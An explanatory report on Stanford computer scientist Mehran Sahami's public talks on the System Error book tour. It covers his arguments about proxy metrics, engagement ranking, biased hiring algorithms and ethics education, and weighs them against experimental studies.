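# Mehran Sahami's public talks and interviews on the System Error book tour

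## What was the System Error tour, and what was Sahami's part in it?

Harper published *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot*, a book about the power of technology companies, on 7 September 2021. Three Stanford professors wrote it: the computer scientist Mehran Sahami, the philosopher Rob Reich, and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, who had served in the Obama administration. They use "Big Tech" to mean the largest technology companies, which in their talks are mainly Facebook (now Meta), Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. From the week of publication until October 2022, they promoted the book in public talks, radio interviews and podcasts. All three usually appeared together, but sometimes only Sahami and Weinstein did, and at least twice in 2022 Sahami appeared without either of them.

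### From spam filters to Stanford

Sahami's field is machine learning, in which programs work out rules from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. His best-known work came early. In 1998, a year before he received his Stanford doctorate, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, described a program that learned to recognize spam from messages people had already sorted into junk and legitimate mail. For each new message it estimated the probability of junk with Bayes' theorem:

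P(junk | message) = P(message | junk) × P(junk) / P(message)

To make P(message | junk) easy to compute, the program treated each feature of a message as independent of the others and multiplied their probabilities. The features were single words, about 35 hand-picked phrases such as "FREE!", and about 20 other signs, such as whether the message arrived at night. Losing a real letter is far worse for the reader than seeing an advertisement, so the researchers let the program discard a message only if it was more than 99.9 percent sure the message was junk. On 251 test messages, the full version caught 98.3 percent of the junk and threw away no legitimate mail. In setting that threshold, the researchers turned a judgement about what people value into a number, and choices of that kind became a main subject of the book.

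Sahami did this work at Stanford, with three co-authors at Microsoft Research. Lulu Garcia-Navarro, who interviewed the authors for NPR's *New Book Answers The Questions*, wrongly placed it at Google. A Microsoft patent application by Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues (1999) lists Sahami as an inventor and claims a priority date of June 1998, about four years before he joined Google full-time.

Sahami's page on a Stanford website, *Mehran Sahami*, lists several years as an engineering manager at Epiphany, then five as a senior research scientist at Google, from 2002 to 2007. Google co-founder Sergey Brin recruited him, according to the speaker biography in the Institute for Public Knowledge's *The Future of Democracy* (2021), a notice for a book launch at New York University. Sahami also taught at Stanford as a lecturer from 2001 to 2006, joined the faculty in 2007 and continued consulting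 for Google part-time until 2010. According to his Stanford University faculty profile, also titled *Mehran Sahami*, he ran education in the computer science department as associate chair from 2007 to 2022 and has chaired the department since 2023.

### The course that became the book

In FutureEd's *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology's Future*, an interview with all three authors, Sahami said Stanford had offered a class on technology and ethics for about 30 years, but the students had changed. The number majoring in computer science had grown about fourfold in 15 years, and some told him they wanted to start a company but could not name a problem it would solve. Weinstein said on NPR that the collaboration began in 2016, when the harms of Big Tech were becoming easier to see.

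Their joint undergraduate course first ran in 2019 as CS 181 and became CS 182 the next year. It asks each student for technical work, a policy memo and a philosophy paper. Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly and think about* (2019) describes several early assignments. In one, students wrote to an imaginary campus leadership about how fast driverless vehicles should go, how they should treat jaywalkers and what should happen after a crash. Another covered Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose prison sentence depended partly on a private company's secret formula for predicting reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had tested the formula and found it biased against Black defendants. The class worked through ProPublica's data, and students could see how past inequalities in who gets stopped and arrested might pass into a model's predictions.

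The authors also taught the material off campus. Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy and civil society, lists an evening version for adults in winter 2019, and Reich told FutureEd that they had tried out classes for technology workers with Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital firm.

Opinions of the course differ. Sahami told FutureEd that most students said they had learned the most from the philosophy paper. The Stanford Review's *CS182*, an essay by a student from the 2019 class, credits the professors with noble intentions but argues that the course fails to make students engage deeply with the issues. Both are weak evidence, since one is a teacher's summary and the other is a single student's opinion. Stanford still lists the course for 2025–26, and slides by Reich and Sahami, in *CS 182*, show that it now has a unit on generative AI.

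The book develops the course into a three-part diagnosis, which Weinstein set out in The Browser's launch-week interview, *System Error*. First, technologists have an optimization mindset, which leads them to pursue the best value of one measurable goal and neglect everything else. Second, venture capitalists, who invest in young companies for a share of ownership, reward growth so strongly that products reach millions of people before anyone understands their effects. Third, politicians deliberately left the industry alone from the 1990s on.

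### The appearances and what remains of them

The record of the tour is uneven, and the best of it comes from the first weeks. NPR and The Browser published transcripts, as did Nonprofit Quarterly for an undated episode of its podcast *Tiny Spark*. These transcripts are the safest sources for Sahami's own words because they name each speaker.

Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021) recaps a launch-week event mostly in paraphrase, but it distinguishes between the three speakers, and the museum also posted the full video. The Stanford Daily's *System Error, Live!* (2021) is a short news report on the Stanford event.

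Several broadcasts survive as audio, with only a description or a list of chapters in writing. These include Politicology's *System Error* (2021), the first half of a two-part conversation, and Levin-Areddy and Quirk's *Big Tech VS Democracy*, an episode of the podcast *Uncertain Things*. KQED's *'System Error' Describes What's Wrong with Big Tech* lists all three authors as guests on the San Francisco station's program *Forum*. Stanford CDDRL's *System Error*, the book's page at a Stanford research center, dates the broadcast to 6 October.

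For much of the rest, there are only announcements. Bay Area Science (2021) listed the talk at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco. For a talk at Northeastern University's Network Science Institute, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein (2021), in *The Interplay of Technology, Ethics, and Policy*, promised case studies to engage the audience. Harvard had two separate events on one day, one online at midday, listed in Harvard Book Store's *Virtual Event* (2021), and one in a student residence that afternoon, listed in Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *System Error* (2021). In 2022, SXSW's *Can You Actually Change Big Tech From Within?* announced a panel at the Texas festival on reform from inside companies, Just Tech's *System Error* (2022) listed an event at a New York venue as lasting a whole working day, and HanaHaus, a café and workspace in Palo Alto, also posted a notice.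 These announcements are good evidence of who planned to speak and where, but they don't establish what Sahami said or whether he attended.

| Date | Host | Format | Speakers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Sept 2021 | Computer History Museum | Online talk; moderator Marietje Schaake | All three authors | Recap and full video |
| 8 Sept 2021 (release) | The Browser | Interview | All three | Transcript |
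| 19 Sept 2021 | NPR | Radio interview with Lulu Garcia-Navarro | All three | Transcript |
| 23 Sept 2021 | Institute for Public Knowledge, New York University | Book launch | All three | Announcement with a viewing link |
| 27 Sept 2021 | Commonwealth Club | In person and online | All three | Announcement |
| 6 Oct 2021 | KQED | Radio program | All three | Episode page |
| 11 Oct 2021 | Stanford, "System Error, Live!" | Outdoor panel; moderator Julie Owono | All three | Report in The Stanford Daily |
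| 17 Nov 2021 (release) | Politicology | Podcast with Ron Steslow | Sahami, Weinstein | Recording and chapter list |
| 1 Dec 2021 | Northeastern University | In person and online | All three | Announcement and abstract |
| 2 Dec 2021, noon | Harvard Book Store | Online talk | All three | Announcement |
| 2 Dec 2021, 4 pm | Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard | In person, led by Jeff Behrends | All three | Announcement |
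| 2022, day not given | SXSW | Panel | Sahami questioning Rumman Chowdhury, Rachel Gillum and Raylene Yung | Schedule entry |
| 22 March 2022 | Betaworks Studios, New York | Conversation; moderator Virginia Heffernan | Sahami, Weinstein | Announcement |
| 2022, unconfirmed | *The Follow-Up Question* | Interview, unconfirmed | Sahami | None confirmed |
| 19 Oct 2022 | HanaHaus | Conversation; moderator Chris Yeh | Sahami, novelist Mike Trigg | Announcement |

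The NPR date in the table comes from the press list on the book's website, System Error, and the date for The Browser comes from the podcast feed of Radio Browser (2021). HanaHaus gave the date as Wednesday, 19 October, without a year. That date fell on a Wednesday in 2022, the year Trigg's novel came out. The table leaves out some smaller stops, such as a 14 October event in Reboot's *system error*, a newsletter for young technologists, and a talk that Town Hall Seattle (2021) released as a podcast a week later.

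### "System Error, Live!"

The Stanford event was held in a campus courtyard on a Monday evening. Stanford CDDRL's *System Error, Live!* (2021) lists the host as Michael McFaul, who directed the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and says Sahami would throw candy into the audience, as he was famous for doing in class. McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *System Error, Live!* (2021) lists the moderator as Julie Owono, who ran the digital-rights group Internet Sans Frontières and was an inaugural member of the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The McCoy Center's page is headed "Event Recap" but only repeats the announcement, so what is known of the discussion comes from The Stanford Daily.

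In September, *The Wall Street Journal* had begun publishing stories based on leaked internal Facebook documents. Less than a week before the panel, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had told Congress that the company put growth ahead of safeguards. At the panel, Owono discussed the two-tier system of justice that the leak had exposed on the platform, then turned to misinformation about elections, hate speech and biased images of women's bodies.

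Reich answered that the problem was the mindset of a whole ecosystem, not Mark Zuckerberg or Facebook. He then laid out the three-part diagnosis and explained the first part using Soylent, a meal-replacement powder whose makers optimized for nutrition and time saved but left out the pleasure of food and of eating in company. Weinstein covered the politics, from permissive policy in the mid-1990s to a White House that understood the problem and a Washington that still did nothing. Sahami covered the second part, venture capital, and called the industry's tie to it "a system that creates incentives to push people to profit-making". Sahami also argued that people now need a system that makes technology safe to use, because opting out has become so hard, and that outsiders should be able to inspect algorithms that learn from past data. He recommended that the students take courses on the other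 side of the divide between science and the humanities.

The Daily published its report online by 1:06 the next morning. The report is short and gives most of this in fragments, so it is better evidence for the outline of who argued what than for exact wording.

### The engineer on the panel

The three men divided the topics in much the same way elsewhere. Reich spoke about democracy and its purpose, Weinstein about government and its failures, and Sahami about what happens inside companies and code. On *Tiny Spark* Sahami introduced himself as a former Google engineer. NPR's interviewer asked him how Big Tech had gone wrong, and he began with decisions in the companies "that we don't get to see". In Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), Reich said Sahami wrote the book to prepare students for the social consequences of their work and to help technology workers and investors make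 better choices.

Sahami had inside knowledge of the industry, but it was narrower than it may have sounded. He knew firsthand how engineers choose goals and write code, and in the CS 182 slides he recalls from his industry years that programmers often gave no thought to the social effects of decisions as they coded them. But he had stopped consulting for Google in 2010, and he lists no job at Facebook, the company that dominated these conversations, in his account of his career. In the NPR, Browser and *Tiny Spark* transcripts, he tells no stories from inside Google either, and his main examples, such as a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, involve companies he is not known to have worked for. The only personal scene is one that *Tiny Spark*'s host, Amy Costello, retold from the book, about his job interview at a small start-up in the late 1990s. The founder had no questions for him and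 announced, with an expletive, that they were all going to be rich.

He also had a financial stake in the system he was criticizing. The Computer History Museum's speaker biography, *Mehran Sahami*, lists him as a limited partner in several venture capital funds and an adviser to high-tech start-ups. A limited partner puts money into a fund and shares in the profit, but the fund's managers choose the companies. The same line appears in the notices for New York University, Northeastern and Betaworks, so he was not hiding it. Still, NPR's introduction mentioned only Google and the spam filter, and Sahami did not mention his investments in any of the three transcripts.

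How much Sahami's investing should count against him is debatable. He stood to gain from venture capital's successes, which gave him a reason to go easy on it, and anyone who hears him propose remedies for it should know that. But his criticism ran against his own financial interest, which makes it somewhat more believable, and he had seen the business as both an investor and an engineer. The biographies name neither the funds nor the start-ups, so they don't show whether he had a stake in any company he discussed.

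## Why did Sahami say technology companies cause harm?

Sahami began by explaining that engineers can't tell a computer to make people better off, so companies choose a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what people care about. On NPR he listed the time people spend on a platform, their clicks and the number of friend connections they make. Activity that a platform records, such as clicks and viewing time, is called engagement. Engagement also brings in money, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. Engineers tune the system to increase engagement for millions or billions of users at once, and what people get increasingly differs from what they want.

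Sahami said at the launch-week event that this gap widens as technology scales, according to the Computer History Museum. His example was time spent on Facebook, which the company can easily measure, though people may gain nothing from hours of misinformation. In the book, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein write that technologists often substitute "what is measurable for what is meaningful".

Companies have an innocent reason to use a proxy. Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day and each reads only a few hundred, according to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), and "keep people entertained" is too vague a goal for a computer to use in choosing which post to show next. Sahami's complaint must therefore be about which proxy companies choose and how aggressively they optimize for it.

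An example with invented numbers shows how the drift can happen. Suppose a video site has three videos to offer one viewer and runs an advertisement every two minutes. A day later, it asks the viewer how worthwhile each video was.

| Video (all numbers invented) | Expected viewing time | Advertisements | Viewer's later rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 12 minutes | 6 | 3 |
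| Guitar lesson | 8 minutes | 4 | 9 |
| Song | 4 minutes | 2 | 7 |

Ranking by viewing time puts the prank compilation first, then the lesson, then the song. Ranking by the later rating puts the lesson first, then the song, then the pranks. If the viewer watches only the top video, the site sells six advertisements under the first ranking and four under the second. Staff who compare only revenue would choose the first ranking, even if none of them wants the viewer to waste an evening.

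With ten million such viewers, the difference is 20 million advertisements, so the temptation grows with the number of viewers. The gap for each viewer stays the same, at least in this example. It would widen only if something else changed, such as video makers noticing that pranks do well and producing more of them.

Sahami's fullest example was YouTube. In *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, a College Board interview with him and Weinstein, he said most parents of children old enough for YouTube would probably say their children spend far too much time there. He added that the videos are hard to monitor and that some children end up wanting to be YouTube stars. Yet the company tries to increase viewing time because more viewing means more advertisements. He concluded that people should not assume YouTube knows what is good for them just because it is expert in online video.

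Sahami offered no survey of parents, and he didn't mention that in his YouTube example the person who objects is a parent, not the child who watches. In his Facebook example, the user who spends the hours is also the one who fails to benefit. Asking users what they value wouldn't necessarily help in the YouTube case, since a nine-year-old might rate a prank compilation highly.

### Why executives kept the metrics

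The NPR interview took place while *The Wall Street Journal* was publishing its stories based on leaked Facebook documents. Sahami said executives keep optimizing the same metrics even after they learn of the harms, because those metrics generate revenue. He also thought companies had become so used to using these metrics to make decisions that they found it hard to do anything else.

*System Error* was already out when Frances Haugen came forward as the source of the Facebook leak. Sahami told College Board that her disclosures were a "great instantiation" of the book's themes. He said Facebook's own researchers had brought their findings to executives, who then had to decide what to optimize. He took Haugen's main point to be that companies were not making the choices society would want, and that regulation was therefore necessary.

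The disclosures support his argument with good evidence of what people inside Facebook knew, but weaker evidence of how much harm the ranking caused. NPR's host said the *Journal*'s reports covered low self-esteem among teenagers on Instagram and anti-vaccine misinformation in Facebook comments. The *Journal* concluded that Facebook knew its main products routinely did harm and had often done little about it. But a company's researchers can be wrong about causes, and unhappy teenagers may be the ones who use Instagram most.

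The motive is even harder to establish. Executives who keep using a metric after being warned about it may be protecting revenue, as Sahami believed, but they may also doubt the research or have no better metric. And one company's documents can't show what executives at YouTube or Twitter knew.

An earlier *Journal* report dealt more directly with ranking. According to *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), the report described how a Facebook research team warned the company in 2018 that its algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. The company allegedly shut the research down.

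Sahami, who had money in venture funds himself, also blamed the investors behind the companies. The Stanford Daily reported that he said at the Stanford event that a "relentless push for profits" can displace worthier and more balanced goals and narrow people's view of their decisions.

On Nonprofit Quarterly's podcast *Tiny Spark*, Amy Costello asked Sahami what he would now say to the founder from his job interview who had promised that everyone would get rich. Sahami answered, "What matters to you other than money?" Costello added that the business had reached a market value of more than $10 billion a couple of years later.

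The story illustrates an attitude, but it concerns one founder in the 1990s and does not connect the money to a harmful product. Venture capital also explains less about Facebook in 2021 than about a start-up. Facebook had been public since 2012, and Reich told NPR that it had exactly one decision-maker, Mark Zuckerberg. Venture investors may have shaped its early practices, but advertising revenue better explains why it kept using the metrics.

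Sahami said on *Tiny Spark* that the technologists, product managers and other individuals who make up Big Tech are by and large "actually good people". If so, replacing them would change little, because their successors would face the same metrics and investors. Sahami concluded that society shouldn't have to count on anyone's good intentions.

This doesn't quite fit his account of executives. An engineer who raises viewing time without knowing the effects is in a different position from an executive who has read the research and carries on. Incentives may explain the executive's decision, but Sahami called such decisions "explicit choices", and it is fair to hold people responsible for their choices.

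### What experiments have found about engagement ranking

Sahami told College Board that the effects of optimizing the wrong things included political polarization and damage to people's mental health. Several later experiments, mostly on Twitter (now X), examined the political effects, but none tested his YouTube example.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, came closest to testing the proxy argument itself. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users, the ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores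 vary), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about that side, by 0.17.

The researchers also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, the engagement ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than date order, even though Twitter's own tests had found that it kept people on the site longer. Sahami described this gap between what keeps people on a site and what they want to see. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations.

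Ranking by what people say they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. They also report that many platforms already use some survey answers in their rankings, although engagement still carries the most weight. Sahami therefore probably oversimplifies when he describes a company that maximizes only viewing time.

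Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a related gap among 715 American users of X in 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They compared each person's own values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values the algorithm promoted conflicted slightly with their own, with a correlation of −0.15.

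The type of engagement may matter. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that went against their values. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm may learn to show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that explanation, and their data on users' own engagement came from only 149 people.

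Changing a feed's ranking can also change how people feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran two parallel ten-day experiments on X with 1,256 people before the 2024 US election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A browser extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down one treatment group's feeds and added more of them to another's, while control groups kept their normal order. Stanford University (2025) reported that *Science* had published the work.

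People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

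The same experiment raises a problem for Sahami's account of why executives kept their metrics. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. If a calmer feed costs a company almost nothing, revenue is a weaker reason to refuse one than he supposed. Still, users with the calmer feed liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but a real drop of about a sixth would matter to an advertising company.

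In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people on Facebook, X and Reddit to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group. They also reported less polarization without a loss of engagement. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, 9,386 kept the study's browser extension for at least a week, so those who stayed may not be typical.

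However, when researchers replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with date order during the 2020 election, they found no significant effect on polarization, as both Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge. A related experiment that reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources also found none. These studies count against any simple claim that engagement ranking has made individual users more hostile. But they could not test whether years of such ranking had changed what everyone posts, which would affect people in both the experimental and control groups.

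A later experiment suggests another reason for caution about the null results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they report that people who switched to the algorithm engaged more and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on views, according to Nature Asia's summary. People who had used the algorithm had become more likely to follow conservative activists, and would still see those accounts in a date-ordered feed. So an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss its earlier effects. But a shift toward one party's priorities isn't polarization, and results from X under Elon Musk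 may not apply to Facebook.

Together, the experiments support Sahami's claim that engagement is a flawed proxy, at least for political posts. They give more mixed support to his claim that optimizing for engagement polarizes people.

### Skill and authority

Sahami also made an argument that does not depend on engagement ranking being harmful. He told College Board that expertise in technology and business is different from knowing what is right for society, especially when the experts profit from the answer. In an example he borrowed from Reich, Zuckerberg controls the speech environment of about three billion people because he built a platform that connects them, but building it did not make him an expert on who should have which rights to speak. Even if he were an expert, Americans do not let one person decide everyone's free speech rights.

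The last step is the most important because it makes the objection about authority rather than expertise. Facebook therefore couldn't answer it by hiring experts on free speech.

The three invented videos show where skill runs out. Suppose the site decides to count both viewing time and later ratings:

score = minutes watched + *w* × rating

If *w* is zero, the prank compilation comes first. The guitar lesson overtakes it once *w* passes two-thirds, and the song does too once *w* passes 2. An engineer can calculate those thresholds and estimate the revenue lost at each. But choosing *w* involves a value trade-off, where more of one good means less of another, and the engineer has no special claim to make that choice for everyone else.

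Someone still has to set the weights in a ranking formula, and a legislature is badly placed to do it. In the same interview, Weinstein suggested that technologists can explain which design decisions favor one value over another, while the public can weigh those values without technical expertise. Companies' experts would then have a large role but not the final say.

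## What did Sahami ask of engineers and their employers?

Executives choose a company's proxy metrics, but Sahami thought engineers also made value judgements in much smaller decisions. On *Tiny Spark* he said that the "very micro choices" engineers make as they build a product put values into it. The 99.9 percent threshold in his own spam filter was one such choice.

Engineers also choose the data that programs learn from. Programs increasingly help decide who gets a mortgage, a job interview or bail, and many of them learn from records of past decisions. Sahami told Nonprofit Quarterly that people wrongly expect these programs to be more objective because they run on computers. If the people who made the earlier decisions were racist or sexist, the program learns to repeat their bias.

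### Amazon's résumé screener

Sahami's main example was a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. Dastin (2018) first reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five unnamed people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

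By 2015, Amazon had realized that the tool was unfair to women applying for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had identified, but Dastin's sources said this could not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

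An example with invented numbers shows why deleting a word may not be enough. Suppose 800 men and 200 women, all equally able, applied to a company, and recruiters hired 20 percent of the men but 10 percent of the women. "Women's" appears on half of the women's résumés and none of the men's. The recruiters ignored the word "executed," which appears on half of the men's résumés and a fifth of the women's.

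| Word (all numbers invented) | Résumés with the word | Share hired, with the word | Share hired, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | 100 | 10% | 18.9% |
| "executed" | 440 | 19.1% | 17.1% |

A program that learns from these records will mark "women's" down. If an engineer deletes that word, the program can still mark up "executed", which men use more often, because recruiters preferred men. Many others among the 50,000 terms could also indicate gender. Some of these may indicate skill too, so deleting them all would make the tool worse at assessing applicants.

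Sahami explained the failed repair differently, calling such systems "black boxes" with millions of numbers that nobody can look at and understand. That makes bias harder to find, but it isn't the whole problem. In the example, anyone can read the figures for both words, and deleting the obvious one still leaves some of the bias.

Sahami also traced this kind of bias to past racism and sexism, but it may arise without them too. Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed to a simpler cause in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Goodman argued that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Such a tool could mark women down even if recruiters had treated every past applicant fairly.

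Sahami's account was broadly accurate but more favorable to Amazon than Dastin's original report. He told NPR that, luckily, a team had audited the algorithm, but Dastin mentions no formal audit. On *Tiny Spark* he said Amazon had not deployed the system at scale. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

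Sahami's account differs most from Dastin's reporting on why Amazon gave up. Sahami said the company scrapped the tool because it couldn't remove all the bias, and was right to. Dastin's sources said the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and produced almost random results. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. A company loses little by dropping a tool that doesn't work, so we can't tell from this case whether Amazon would have dropped a biased tool that saved it money.

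### Testing a product and deciding not to release it

Sahami worried most about tools whose bias nobody detects. At the launch-week event, he said companies should study what a new product might do before releasing it, instead of trying to fix it after it has spread. The Computer History Museum reports that he wanted them to ask who would benefit, who would be harmed and who would be left out, and to have guidelines for measuring a model before using it widely. They should scrap any prototype whose faults they can't fix, and keep studying the effects of what they release.

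"An error rate is just not an error rate", Sahami said, because the errors affect people's lives. An overall rate can also hide which people are affected most. If a tool is wrong about 3 percent of one group and 23 percent of another, its overall error rate is only 5 percent when the second group makes up a tenth of the population.

He returned to the subject late in the tour, more than a year after the book came out, in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, given shortly before a Munich conference on 12–14 January 2023. He said companies should routinely audit every new deployment, and noted that some large companies had already pulled back from facial recognition because of social concerns and reputational risk.

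His advice does not specify how much bias is acceptable. On *Tiny Spark* he called it "wishful thinking" to expect systems with no bias, which is partly why he wanted audits and due process. So he can't have meant that companies should scrap every tool with some bias. A sensible test would compare the tool with the recruiters it would assist or replace, who may also be biased, but he did not discuss that comparison in any of these interviews.

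### Why he wanted ethics to be everyone's job

When Sahami spoke to The Innovator, some companies were appointing a chief AI ethics officer. He thought this could backfire if the officer's job was to sign off on legal compliance, because everyone else could then stop worrying about ethics. He also considered compliance a lower standard than trying to do the right thing. He wanted every employee to take responsibility for the products they worked on.

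When asked on *Tiny Spark* to name a company that did this well, Sahami chose Hugging Face, a machine-learning start-up whose chief executive had said that ethics should be everyone's job. The example is limited because Hugging Face was small enough for its staff to discuss a difficult decision in one room. Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021) put its staff at 60.

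Hugging Face also hired ethics specialists. Margaret Mitchell, who had founded Google's Ethical AI team, joined in August 2021, and the Berkman Klein Center gives her title as Chief Ethics Scientist. VentureBeat later reported that the company had hired Giada Pistilli, who has a doctorate in philosophy. These hires are consistent with Sahami's objection to leaving ethics to one person or office, but they suggest that even a company that makes ethics everyone's job may need some people who work on it full-time.

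The Innovator's interviewer objected that when everyone is responsible, it can happen that no one takes responsibility. Sahami answered, "You get what you reward." He said that companies should evaluate and pay people for testing and auditing just as they do for producing software, and that this could mean rewarding a team that decides a product is too risky to release.

This is a better answer than an appeal to conscience, but it brings back the problem of proxy metrics. A company that pays for completed audits will get more audits, though not necessarily more careful ones. A decision not to release a product is even harder to reward, because it brings in no revenue and nobody can be sure the product would have caused harm. The managers who would have to reward that decision report to the same executives whose incentives Sahami criticized.

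Companies can also cut this work by spreading it across teams. Meta's Responsible Innovation Team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others, who advised product teams across the company. People Matters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta was splitting the team up and would reassign most of its members without guaranteeing their jobs. A spokesman said Meta remained committed to the team's goals but thought more specialized teams would use its resources better. That may have been true, but it would have been hard for outsiders to check once the work was spread across the company.

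### What he asked of universities

Sahami wanted students to consider ethical questions before they started working. "Ethics cannot be just a class on the side", he said at a conference on teaching responsible computing, according to Stanford HAI. He favored embedded ethics, which makes ethics part of ordinary computer science courses, and told College Board that Stanford was working on such a program with Harvard, MIT and other universities. Reich also said at the launch-week event that one compulsory ethics course would not be enough.

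Harvard started its program in 2017. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes how a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy designs a short module with the course's professor, leads the class sessions and writes an assignment. Students analyze an ethical problem connected to the technical material, propose a solution and defend it. Sahami gave The Innovator the example of privacy, which can conflict with a legitimate interest in searching private messages for evidence of child exploitation. He said that students can learn to recognize that value trade-off, but that the political system has to settle it.

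All three authors also wanted more study across disciplines. Weinstein told College Board that computer science majors did surprisingly little reading and writing, and struggled with questions that have no right answer. He argued that an engineer who has never faced such questions may never ask whether a company is optimizing for the right thing.

Sahami also asked for earlier access to computing. On *Tiny Spark* he said Stanford's introductory course was almost evenly split between men and women, but about two-thirds of computer science majors were men. Women tended to take their first course later, sometimes as seniors, when it was too late to complete the major. He traced the problem back to school, where boys tend to take the keyboard from girls. He said the aim was to help everyone understand technology's role in their lives and how they could influence it, as well as to produce more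 technologists.

Evaluations of embedded ethics have mostly measured attitudes, and the results are encouraging. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested two modules in an early programming course. Students became more interested in ethics and more confident about raising ethical issues, according to the university's *Publications and Presentations*. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), in a review of earlier work, describes a second study in which students' scores fell between semesters but another module brought them back up. That study suggested that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, might be enough, which gives some support to Sahami's preference for returning to ethics throughout a degree.

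Horton's group also asked students who had gone on to work placements whether the modules had helped them there. Their answers suggested so, but the researchers called for further assessment. Self-reports are weak evidence of conduct, since people who enjoyed a class may overstate its effect. In *Responsible Computing*, McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues (2022) followed students taught by a different, peer-led method and found that over time they mostly remembered and applied ethics closely related to their own identity.

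Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism felt better able to handle ethical issues and expected workplaces to respond better when someone raised them. But they also agreed slightly more with statements such as "Biases in datasets can always be corrected with the right techniques", a belief Sahami used the Amazon story to challenge. The survey can't show that the courses caused these differences, and the researchers did not ask about embedded modules separately.

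Abdalla and colleagues studied something closer to behavior, surveying 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Pay came first among the six listed considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About 65 percent had applied to at least one of the five Big Tech companies, although all respondents came from schools that taught some AI ethics. The sample was small, and there was no comparison group, so the students might have cared even less about ethics without the teaching. Still, the survey gives reason not to assume that students who can discuss an ethical problem will turn down a job because of it.

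### Can employees change a company from within?

Weinstein, not Sahami, argued that workers have power because their skills are scarce. He told College Board that companies were in a "war for talent", so they would have to change if young technologists took these issues seriously. At the launch-week event, he acknowledged that many employees who worried about their companies' products felt powerless.

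His argument depends on the job market. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, many students felt they could not be selective, and one would have been grateful for any computing job. Employees with secure jobs may also have little influence. The same researchers cite work by Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers' ethical concerns were usually about how others would use the technology, while they mainly influenced its design.

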